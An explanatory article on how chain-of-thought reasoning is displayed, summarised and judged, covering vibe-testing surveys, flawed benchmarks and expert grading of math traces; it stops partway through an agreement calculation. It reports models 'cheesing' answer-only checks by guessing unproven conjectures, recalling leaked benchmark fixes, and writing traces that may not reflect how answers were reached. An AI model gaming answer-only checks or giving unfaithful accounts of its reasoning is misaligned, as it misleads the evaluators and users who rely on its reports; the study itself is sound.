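# Judging chain-of-thought reasoning by reading it: what practitioners' impressions can and cannot show

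## What displayed reasoning is and what can be asked of it

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as intermediate steps before its final answer. Early chat models mostly wrote one when a user asked for it. Since late 2024, developers have also offered reasoning models, which they train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Many products display some version of this text beside the answer, and people who work with the models read it and judge how well the model reasons. That judgment can determine which model a team adopts and how far a user trusts an answer. How reliable it is depends on which version of the text the reader saw and what they meant by "reasons well".

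### How a model writes its steps

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each run, called a forward pass, the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again. A reasoning model writes its reasoning trace (the full, unedited chain of thought of one response) this way, then writes the answer the same way, with the question and the finished trace as input. According to OpenAI, a trace can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long, which at the upper end would fill dozens of printed pages.

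Writing steps can improve answers because a single forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) states the consequence formally. It describes a reasoning task as a chain of states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁), where x is the problem and each result determines the next operation. The process halts at the first k for which a test H(x, sₖ) is true, and nobody knows k in advance. A network of fixed depth can carry out a fixed sequence of operations, but it cannot in general keep going until some condition holds. Writing down the intermediate results gets around this limit, since every new token starts a fresh pass that can use the results already written. The paper cites a theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised version of the transformer, the type of network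 behind most current language models, can simulate t(n) steps of any Turing machine if it writes t(n) steps on an input of length n.

A small example in Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, makes the point concrete. The question is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the displayed reasoning applies Euclid's algorithm:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
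147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Each line takes the divisor and the remainder from the line above. The procedure stops when the remainder is zero, and the answer is 21. Another pair of numbers might need two lines or ten. A model that writes out the lines only has to get one division right at a time.

Reinforcement learning explains much of how such traces look. In its simplest form, the model writes many responses to a problem with a known answer, a program compares each final answer with the reference, and training makes the responses with correct answers more probable. Training therefore strengthens any writing habit that raises the chance of a right final answer, such as rechecking a sum or backing out of a dead end. Because the score applies to the whole response and gives no separate credit for valid steps, training also reinforces false steps in responses that reach the right answer. The score does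 not depend on whether a person can follow the text or whether the text mentions everything that influenced the answer.

Developers can add other rewards, for readable language or for the quality of single steps, so few real systems will match this simple picture. But a reward for each step may also fail to measure whether the step is valid. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of methods for grading traces, describes two ways to train a process reward model, which scores each step. One uses steps that annotators have marked as correct or incorrect. The other uses estimates of how likely a given step is to lead to the right final answer, and requires only the known answer. A false step that tends to lead to the right answer will score well under these estimates.

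### Trace, summary and explanation

The text in a "thinking" panel may be the raw trace, but more often it is a reasoning summary, a shorter text made from the trace. If someone asks a model how it got its answer, the response is a post-hoc explanation, a justification written after the answer. The three are easy to confuse because each can be a first-person account in orderly steps.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning traces of their hosted models, according to their developer documentation. This documentation covers the API, the interface through which other programs call the models, and consumer apps may differ in detail. OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini models return a summary of the reasoning only if the developer requests one. Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty field unless a summary is requested, while Claude Opus 4.6 and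 earlier models return a summary by default. Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason for summarising.

Anthropic also discloses that a separate model, not the one the user called, writes the summary. The phrasing and tidy order of the displayed steps may therefore come partly from the summarising model rather than the one the reader means to judge. Anthropic states that summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but its page includes no measurement of how well they do so. It adds that with its older models, up to and including the 4.6 versions of Opus and Sonnet, the displayed text is more detailed at the start than later on. A reader who did not know this could easily conclude that the model starts carefully and then rushes.

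Users who see a summary can check the length of the full trace, but not what the summary leaves out. All three companies bill for the full trace, and OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens with each response. Google nonetheless advises developers who get an unexpected response to study the summary to see how the model broke down the task and reached its conclusion. This is sensible advice for finding a misread instruction, but the summary is much weaker support for judging reasoning quality, because it can omit a wrong turn or hide a gap and the reader cannot tell.

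Open-weight models, by contrast, can be downloaded and run by anyone, and whoever runs one receives every token it writes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek also returns the chain of thought itself through its hosted API, in a field beside the answer, as its *Thinking Mode* documents. In one sample, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. In the two-sentence trace, the model restates the request and notes that it needs the date before it can call the weather function. It then calls the date function. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks people who serve its open-weight gpt-oss models through a chat interface to return the raw chain of thought unless a request excludes it, but notes that its own hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

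Explanations in the reply need to be treated separately from the displayed reasoning. In the greatest common divisor example, the reply opens with "I'll use the **Euclidean algorithm**", but the reasoning before it has already arrived at 21, so the future tense is only a manner of presentation. When a user asks a follow-up question about how the model got there, the model may no longer have its trace. DeepSeek drops the trace of an earlier turn from the model's input unless that turn involved a tool call, meaning a request to an outside program. OpenAI describes a similar default for its models released before GPT-5.6, while the GPT-5.6 models keep earlier reasoning where it is available. Without the trace, the model composes its explanation from the question and the visible reply, which are all an outsider would have.

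### Four questions in one verdict

"It reasons well" can mean that the answer is correct. It can also mean that each step is valid, meaning it follows logically from the question and the earlier steps, or that the steps contribute to reaching the answer. Or it can mean that the text reflects the computation that produced the answer, which researchers call faithfulness. When developers announce a model's reasoning ability, they mostly report whether its answers are correct. Nwadike and colleagues argue that evaluators should also test validity and faithfulness, because a score for correct answers does little to explain why a model succeeds or fails. Establishing one of these properties does not establish the others, as very small examples can show.

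A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by "cancelling the sixes" gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid step, and graders find the same thing in models' solutions to hard mathematics problems. Reasoning can also contain only true statements and still end in a wrong answer. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a model might write that the digits of 1071 add up to 9 and those of 462 to 12, that 3 therefore divides both, and then reply "3". The answer is wrong because 7 also divides both numbers. The error is the unwritten step from a common divisor to the greatest one, so a reader who checks the written lines one at a time will not find it.

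Valid steps can also be unnecessary. OpenAI's example of a reasoning summary, for the question "What is the capital of France?", names Paris in its first sentence. It then adds remarks that are true but don't help find the capital, such as that the city is known for its history, art and culture, and that a hint of that charm might suit the reply.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to judge from the text. The numbers 1071 and 462 are a common example of Euclid's algorithm, so a model's training data may well have included them with the answer. Suppose the model retrieves 21 from memory and writes out the three divisions because worked solutions usually contain them. The answer is correct, every step is valid, and each line belongs in a proper solution, but the text misdescribes how the model got 21. A model that did depend on the divisions could produce the same text.

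Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from memorisation, which is near-exact recall, and from what they call comprehension, which is answering from learned associations. One of their examples is a multiple-choice item about Sammy, who wanted to go where the people were. A model can pick the right answer from the link between "people" and the option "populated areas", without any chain of steps. A reasoning model can still write a paragraph of deliberation before giving that answer. A faithful trace can also lead to a wrong answer. If a trace contains a wrong remainder and carries it through to the final answer, it may accurately reflect the computation.

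### The survey's criteria

Researchers who grade traces for a living have had their own trouble with vocabulary, and Lee and Hockenmaier wrote their survey partly to sort it out. They propose four criteria for a step:

- Groundedness: the step is factually true according to the query, which includes the question and any documents supplied with it.
- Validity: the step contains no errors of inference or calculation, given the steps before it.
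- Coherence: the earlier steps have supplied what this step presupposes.
- Utility: the step contributes to getting the correct final answer.

In the published version of the survey, Lee and Hockenmaier call the first of these factuality.

Their example for telling groundedness from validity is the false step "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the query states that he died in 1955, the step is ungrounded because it contradicts the information supplied, which points to a misreading. If earlier steps instead established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid because 1955 follows from them, which points to a bad inference.

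Some researchers call a reasoning step valid only if the earlier steps entail it. Others require only that it not contradict them, so an irrelevant remark that Einstein enjoyed sailing would count as valid. The share of valid steps also depends on how the trace is divided. Some methods split it at every sentence and others at blank lines, so two graders can report different shares even if they agree about every claim in the text.

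A step is coherent if the reader has been given what they need to follow it. The step "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it explains where the 42 came from, but it may still be valid if the 42 can be derived from the question. Lee and Hockenmaier concede that coherence is more subjective than the other criteria. They cite the trivial statement that a part of something is present in that thing, which one group of annotators marked as a necessary step and another marked as unnecessary.

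The criteria fit the four questions only in part:

| Question | Criterion in the survey | What a judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | None; the survey treats answer accuracy separately | A reference answer |
| Is each step valid? | Groundedness and validity, with coherence for gaps between steps | The steps themselves and the knowledge to check them |
| Do the steps contribute to reaching the answer? | Utility | A correct solution to compare with, or repeated runs from a given step |
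| Does the text reflect the computation? | None of its own | Experiments on the model |

A reasoning step can be useful in two senses, and some steps are useful in only one of them. In the first sense, a step is useful if it belongs to a correct solution. In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four given numbers, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24 complete the solution. In the second sense, a step is useful in proportion to the chance of reaching the correct answer from there, even if the step is invalid. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is useful only in this second sense, because it belongs to no correct solution but immediately gives the right answer, 1/4. Someone who praises a model because its steps "get somewhere" should say which sense they mean. Even a measured rise in the chance of a right answer would show only that the text helps once it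 is there, not that it gives the real grounds for the answer.

The word "faithfulness" is ambiguous in the research literature too. Lee and Hockenmaier find that it most often means logical consistency between a text and the query or the steps before it, which a careful reader can check. Other researchers use it to mean accurate representation of the model's internal process, which is the sense that matters for the fourth question. The survey places this second sense under coherence, because it considers a final step unfaithful if the earlier steps do not support it. With this criterion, a reader can identify answers that visibly fail to follow from the text, but not the case where the model remembers 21 and then writes out three correct divisions, because the last line fully supports the answer.

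## How practitioners test models and how their verdicts compare with benchmarks

Outside research, people usually test a model by giving it a few tasks of their own and forming an opinion from reading the responses, which they often call vibe-testing. They rarely mark its steps against written criteria like those in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey. Developers and researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed scoring rule. Users often find that a model's score doesn't match their impression of it. This can happen because the two measure different things or because one of them is wrong.

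### What vibe-testers do

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media such as X and Reddit about how they try out models. Almost all had a technical background and 92% used AI tools every day, so the results describe keen users, not users in general. Of those who answered, 82% had vibe-tested a model and 14% weren't sure, perhaps because it is hard to say where ordinary use ends and testing begins.

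Nearly three quarters tried tasks from their own work, and about two thirds compared the outputs of different models. About 45% gave deliberately vague instructions to see how a model would handle them. Only 39% reran the same prompt to check whether the result was consistent, although a model samples its text and may answer differently each time. About half made up their prompts as they went along, and 10% had a consistent set. Some (18%) had a "golden prompt", one test they always used to evaluate a new model.

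When the survey asked which aspects of a response mattered most, allowing several choices, 92% of respondents chose correctness, 59% clarity and structure, and 41% fit with their own workflow. The published answers don't show how respondents decided whether a response was correct. A programmer can run the code, but someone who asks for an explanation of an unfamiliar subject may have little to go on except whether it sounds right.

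Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models, half of them YouTube reviews and the rest Reddit threads, blog posts and news articles. One thread is titled "Why does this model 'feel smarter' than the leaderboard?" The researchers used two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out the individual tests in each report, then checked the results by hand. They selected reports for variety and for describing a concrete test, so the collection shows which tests people run but not how common each one is.

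The definition of vibe-testing derived from the survey and the reports has two parts: vibe-testers adapt both what they test and how they judge the output. The first part covers the type of task, its difficulty, the background the prompt supplies and how tightly it constrains the response, among other things. The second covers correctness, clarity, tone, mental effort for the reader, fit with the user's work and several other qualities, including whether the model seems human. In an example from Tom's Guide, the prompt called for an explanation in terms of cooking for a nontechnical audience, and the reviewer described the answer with phrases such as "highly intuitive" and "familiar and accessible". An engineer who wanted a precise account of the same subject would have written a different prompt and might have found the cooking analogy tiresome.

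None of the eleven entries on the judging side of the full list covers whether each step follows from the one before. Correctness means that the output meets the requirements of the task. Clarity includes "logical flow", but only as part of how readable and well organised a response is. Someone who concludes from a vibe test that a model reasons well has therefore probably judged that its answers were right and its text was easy to follow. They may also have checked the steps, as mathematicians did when they read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini-high (see the next section), but the usual practice doesn't require it.

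### Informal checks in product teams

People who build products on language models have more at stake than a reviewer, and more reason to test systematically. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 of them between February and May 2025. They included engineers, data scientists, designers, researchers and marketing staff at organisations from startups to Fortune 500 companies, in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Most used existing models through an API and had to evaluate a whole product, including its prompts, interface and document retrieval system.

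Twelve of the 19 described starting with vibe checks. One called these checks "irreplaceable", and others spoke of gut feeling, but only three could explain at all clearly what they did. The more articulate accounts differ a lot from one another:

- A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters and entered the results in a very large spreadsheet. She asked herself whether each line sounded like a real person speaking, and like that character, and gave it a mark out of ten.
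- A data scientist who worked on tools for law enforcement began by prompting models by hand to learn what he should look for. He then generated many more responses with different prompts, models and settings, and gave them to users to rate.
- A researcher at an educational platform kept a list of the qualities that he had noticed himself liking or disliking. He gave the list to a language model as criteria and asked it to point to particular strengths and weaknesses, but made the final decision himself.

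The designer conceded that her verdict was ultimately "based on vibes". Her spreadsheet still has an advantage over a gut feeling because a colleague could run the same prompts and dispute her marks.

Several participants used public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model. None reported using large general benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, to evaluate their products, and one called them "bordering on useless" for this purpose. The reasons are fairly clear from the interviews. The developer of a healthcare system that transcribes clinical conversations worried that a single wrong word could negate an entire report, and a general benchmark does not measure how often that happens. There was no answer key for the creative writing assistant. Benchmarks also score only the model, while a product can fail because it retrieved the wrong document or because someone worded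 the prompt badly.

Even within a team, people may disagree about whether an output is a failure. A participant who worked on voice interfaces for cars described sessions in which users thought aloud while trying the system. Sometimes the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff saw a bug, but the user was delighted and felt it had done just what they wanted. Benchmark designers would have to side with one of them to score that response as right or wrong.

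The teams often couldn't work out what to change from the results of their own evaluations either. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap and found it in 17 of the 19 interviews. One participant gave the example of a score of 4.6 out of ten with no known cause. Another team learned from a tester that its chatbot seemed patronising, but could not tell whether to change the tone, the instructions about the chatbot's persona or the length of its responses.

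van der Maden and colleagues conclude that vibe checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models rather than a stopgap until better metrics arrive. The interviews support this as an explanation of why teams keep using them. They offer much less support for the accuracy of the checks. The study relies on what participants said about their own practice, and it did not compare their verdicts with any independent measure, so it can't tell us how often a vibe check picks the better system.

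### How far impressions and scores diverge

Itzhak and colleagues asked respondents whether a model had ever felt significantly better or worse than its reported scores suggested. Of those who answered, 86% said yes. The published percentages are consistent with 38 yes answers out of 44.

The question was whether this had ever happened, so one disappointment was enough for a yes, even from someone who generally trusted benchmarks. Respondents also rated how closely their impressions matched published results in general, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very closely). Half chose 5 or 6, fewer than a quarter chose anything below the midpoint, and nobody chose 7. So most of these users had come across a clear mismatch, but many of them still found the scores a fair guide. Some of that agreement may come from the scores themselves, since about nine in ten respondents knew at least something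 of the published results for the models they used, and knowing that a model ranks highly can bias a person's impression of it.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because users judge different qualities from those benchmarks measure. When asked what benchmarks fail to measure well, 61% of respondents chose fit with their workflow, 41% chose style, tone or personality, and 34% chose the handling of ambiguous requests. A model can solve more programming problems than another and still be more annoying to work with. In that case the score and the user's impression are both right, but neither justifies a general claim that one model reasons better.

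Differences in the tasks have a similar effect. A benchmark score averages over many problems, so a model with a high score may still be poor at the one kind of task a user cares about. The user's own test will show this. But with only a handful of prompts, the weaker of two similar models can come out ahead by luck, and a tester who improvises different prompts for each model will have trouble noticing.

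### An experiment with simulated users

Itzhak and colleagues automated the process to find out how much the tasks and the criteria matter. They took 100 problems from each of two benchmarks of short Python exercises, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and wrote profiles of four imaginary users. One is a beginner, an undergraduate with limited Python experience who needs code that is "very clear and well-explained". Another is an advanced developer who prefers efficient solutions with minimal guidance. Each profile also includes weights from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity and workflow fit.

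A language model then rewrote each problem as that user might have put it, without changing the task. Two models answered, and a program ran the benchmark's tests on their code. If only one model's code passed, that model won. Otherwise, other language models served as judges and compared the two responses on each quality from the user's point of view, and the weights in the profile determined the winner. The judges saw each pair twice, once in each order, because the order can sway them.

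One of the pairs was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a less capable open-weight model from the same company. The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won on MBPP+.

| Version of the prompt | Beginner | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark wording | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| One to three words added to suit the user | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Full rewrite to suit the user | 0.77 | 0.58 |

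In the top row, the two imaginary users have the same prompts and differ only in their criteria, but GPT-5.1 goes from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory. In the beginner's column, the criteria stay the same and only the prompt changes. The full rewrite reverses the result, from 0.03 to 0.77, while a neutral paraphrase barely changes it. Either part of the definition of vibe-testing, the prompts or the criteria, can therefore change the winner on its own.

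The reason seems to be mostly the models' default styles. When the researchers read some of the responses, they found that GPT-5.1 often gave a short answer centred on the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote at length, like a tutor. One of the original problems is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. The beginner's version also requires an explanation before each block of code, a recap, and a few small experiments to try. With that version, the judges were comparing two models that had both been told to teach, rather than one that taught unasked and one that didn't.

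Correctness had very little effect on GPT-5.1's win rate of 0.03. In a separate analysis, the researchers counted every problem that both models had solved as a tie. With the original prompts and the beginner's profile, 94% of comparisons were ties. The win rate therefore mostly reflects a preference between two working programs, not weak reasoning.

No human beginner took part. The judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two of the three were also contestants. When Itzhak and colleagues excluded the contestants' votes, the beginner's figure still rose from 0.07 to 0.72, which makes simple favouritism an unlikely explanation. The rise was smaller, though still large, when a different model wrote the rewrites and GPT-5.1 was not a judge. The figure then went from 0.04 to 0.40, and GPT-OSS-20B remained the winner. The effect also varied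 between pairs. For the beginner, Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 0.48 to 0.93 against the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, while Qwen3-32B stayed at 0.54 against Qwen3-14B.

The researchers also asked six graduate students to judge 12 comparisons each, though none came from the pairing in the table. The students agreed with the language models about 89% of the time on the original prompts but only 50% of the time on the rewritten ones, where they agreed with one another 40% of the time. This part of the study used very few items, and Itzhak and colleagues treat it as inconclusive. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed panel of automated judges can reverse its verdict when the prompt or the criteria change, but it leaves open whether real beginners would do the same.

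The students found the task exhausting, and several said afterwards that when responses were especially long, they had sometimes skimmed and relied on rules of thumb. A busy user with a reasoning trace of several thousand words is unlikely to read more carefully than these students, who could read code and had an hour for 12 comparisons.

### Errors in the benchmark

Benchmarks can contain mistakes, although the discussion so far has treated their scores as correct and tried to explain only the impressions. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which for a time was a standard measure of how well models write software. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The change must pass every test in a set that the model never sees.

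OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138. Some tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over unimportant details. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Other tests were too broad. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

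The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3, and comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. That is still a lot, because the leading score of 80.9% left only 19% of the problems unsolved. At that level, a difference of a few points between two models may reflect the tests more than the models.

Faulty tests lower scores, but OpenAI also found a problem that raises them. The projects are public, so models may have seen the solutions in training. To check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so with little more than a task's identification number. The two kinds of error work in opposite directions, and leaked solutions may help some models more than others, so nobody can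 correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

An early sign of the leak came from a chain of thought. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter had perhaps been added "around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to versions of the web framework Django. It was recalling the project's history instead of working out what the task needed. The benchmark counted the solution as a success, and only someone who read the reasoning could see anything odd.

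OpenAI sells some of the models that the benchmark ranks, so it has an interest in how people regard the scores. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". Three experts had checked each problem before it entered the set, yet the faults remained. Users who felt that a model was better or worse at real programming than its score implied could well have been right.

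These flaws in benchmarks don't make an impression a safer guide than a score. The engineers could find the narrow and wide tests because they could inspect the problems, tests and reference solutions. An impression from a few improvised prompts may contain just as many errors, but it usually leaves no record that others could check.

### A trial of perceived and measured speed

Practitioners' impressions of speed can be checked against measurements, unlike their preferences for one model over another. In the first half of 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools for each one. According to Bowley's (2026) summary in *METR’s developer productivity research*, the developers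 were 19% slower with AI but thought it was speeding them up. The trial didn't test whether they could tell a valid argument from an invalid one, but it does show that experienced people, working on projects they knew well, could be wrong even about whether AI made their own work faster or slower.

More recent estimates no longer show the slowdown. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) puts the original slowdown at 20% and reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

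METR does not trust these estimates either, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. The comparison requires developers to do some work without AI, but according to Bowley, some had come to rely on it so much that they refused. If the people and tasks that benefit most stay out of the experiment, the measured gain will be too small. METR thinks it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more, in a passage quoted in the Birchtree blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

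Asking developers how much faster they feel is a weak substitute for the controlled experiment, which has run into trouble. Some developers report very large gains, but METR warns that such estimates proved quite unreliable in the first trial. When METR (2026) introduced a new survey on AI use in May, it described surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. They are cheap and can address questions that other methods can't, but respondents struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately.

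## Checking the steps: what expert readers and graders find

A reader who knows the subject can check whether each step of a chain of thought follows, something most vibe tests leave out. Researchers have asked mathematicians and former olympiad contestants to do this for several thousand solutions written by language models. Nearly all of this work is in mathematics, where experts mostly agree on what an error is and many problems have a known answer.

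### How to check a trace

The checker first divides the trace into steps small enough to judge one at a time, then tests each step against the question and the steps before it. The checker marks the first step that fails, and finally asks whether the answer changes when the errors are corrected.

Take the question of how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. The usual method is to add the multiples of 2 to the multiples of 3, then subtract the multiples of 6, because they appear in both counts. Suppose a model writes:

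1. There are 50 multiples of 2.
2. There are 33 multiples of 3.
3. Together that makes 50 + 33 = 84.
4. This counts the 17 multiples of 6 twice.
5. 84 − 17 = 67, so the answer is 67.

The answer is right, but step 3 is wrong because 50 + 33 = 83. Step 4 is also wrong, since 100 ÷ 6 is about 16.7 and there are only 16 multiples of 6 in the range. Both results are too large by one, so the errors cancel when step 5 subtracts the second from the first. The correct subtraction, 83 − 16, also gives 67.

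Someone who only compares the answer with the key will miss both errors. Someone who corrects only the first error will get 83 − 17 = 66 and may decide that the model's answer was wrong. Only a checker who corrects both steps can see that 67 is the right answer and that the written steps don't establish it. Step 5 is hard to classify because the subtraction is done correctly but starts from two wrong numbers.

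Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had to settle this question for *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. If a model gets x = 2 where x should be 3 and then follows the rules of algebra, experts can reasonably disagree about whether the later steps are correct. The researchers therefore asked graders only for the earliest error. This gives graders a clear target, but in the example above they would record the faulty sum in step 3 and nothing about the multiples of 6.

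Their definition of an error covers wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions or justifications. One of their published examples contains a false step that is easy to miss. The task is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model subtracts 360 and correctly gets cos 208°. It then writes, correctly, that cosine is symmetric about 180°, but follows this with the false formula cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The correct formula is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives n = 152. A reader who remembers the symmetry may accept the model's formula, although trying θ = 0 would show that it is false, because cos 0° is 1 and cos 180° is −1.

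Dividing the text into steps also took work, because some models put a blank line after almost every statement while others put several inferences in one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues had a language model insert new breaks so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning, and removed any solution whose final answer changed as a result. Someone checking a single trace can divide it by hand, but should do so before judging the steps.

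### Fourteen mathematicians and o3-mini-high

The most detailed expert reading of raw reasoning traces comes from Epoch AI. For *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked 14 mathematicians to analyse 29 traces that OpenAI's o3-mini-high had written for problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. OpenAI ran the model and supplied the traces. The model answered 13 of the 29 problems correctly, but this isn't an estimate of its general success rate because Epoch did not receive all the traces from the evaluation.

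The mathematicians all agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. On about 66% of the traces, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results from the literature. It could often find the right theorems even when a problem's author had disguised the technique needed to solve it.

The mathematicians were less impressed by the model's rigour. One called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" that ran quick experiments to understand a problem. In one trace it reached a correct conjecture informally and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing", and it is possible because FrontierMath checks only the final answer, usually a number or a formula. The mathematicians found some cheesing in a substantial minority of the 13 correct responses, but they gave more than half the top mark, which meant no cheesing at all.

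By reading the traces, graders could also distinguish between failures that receive the same benchmark score. About 18% of the incorrect responses, or roughly three of the 16, were very close to a solution. In a problem about partitions, the model only had left to add up a series of values it had already found, and the problem's author was impressed by how close it came. Most of the others were further from a solution, to varying degrees.

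Around 75% of the 29 traces, or about 22, contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas. One mathematician noticed that the model would give the name of a formula and then put a placeholder where it could not supply the details. The model also tried to fetch information from web addresses that didn't exist. Only 16 traces ended in a wrong answer, so at least about six of the traces with correct answers must have contained a hallucination.

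The mathematicians differed most on whether the reasoning resembled a human's. On a scale from 1 (not human-like at all) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human mathematician), the ratings varied with both the rater and the trace. Some of the text expressed curiosity and explored several approaches. But the text could also include repeated statements that the work was finished, followed by expressions of doubt and the same arithmetic again. Resemblance to human reasoning is a poor guide to validity, because a mathematician's private notes may be full of false starts.

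Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the traces may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. They did not prioritize faithfulness, so their findings describe only the written argument.

The study's verdict on the limits of such models is now dated. Most of the mathematicians thought that o3-mini-high lacked creativity and depth of understanding, and one compared it to a keen graduate student who can name many results but hasn't absorbed them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems, was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. But these scores cover only final answers, so we can't tell from them whether the newer models prove their conjectures or guess more successfully.

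### Invalid steps behind correct answers

Zheng and colleagues measured how often solutions with correct answers contain errors in their reasoning. They collected solutions from twelve open 2024 models in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, and had experts check both those that reached the right answer and those that didn't.

| Problem set | Level | Correct answers in the set | With at least one invalid step |
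|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

The rate of errors in solutions with correct final answers rose with difficulty for every model, and no model was much worse than the rest. A correct final answer was therefore a good sign of valid reasoning on school problems but almost no sign of it on the hardest set. When these models gave a wrong answer, the experts almost always found an error in the reasoning. Solutions with a wrong answer and no error found made up less than 1%, and the researchers removed them.

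These percentages are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced the ones in the study. They also exclude about 30% of the solutions that experts examined, mostly because the experts could not agree on them.

Better models narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, a later collection (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs by six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked 43% of the proofs as correct.

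Part of the collection comes from MathArena, a benchmark that scores final answers. Dekoninck and colleagues kept only the MathArena solutions that reached the right answer and checked whether their proofs were valid. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer scores, but when a correct answer also needed a valid proof to count, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. A team choosing between the two models for work that needs sound arguments could not have seen this difference in the benchmark scores.

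The judges read the models' final solutions, not their reasoning traces. A trace may contain a justification or a doubt that the solution omits. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of these.

### How far experts agree

All these rates depend on who did the marking. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, who had to pass a test first. But they still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, which made them slower and less accurate, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

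Three experts examined each solution, and the researchers added a fourth and a fifth if the first three disagreed. They kept a solution only if three experts gave the same verdict, including the same location for any first error. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts had all agreed on 47.8% of those with an error and 80.1% of those without. For grade-school problems, the figures were 66.7% and 95.9%. Some of the gap between flawed and correct solutions arises because experts who agree that a solution fails can still name different steps.

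A simple yes or no produces more agreement. Dekoninck and colleagues had a second judge grade about 10% of their proofs, and the two verdicts matched 90.4% of the time. From this they estimated how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

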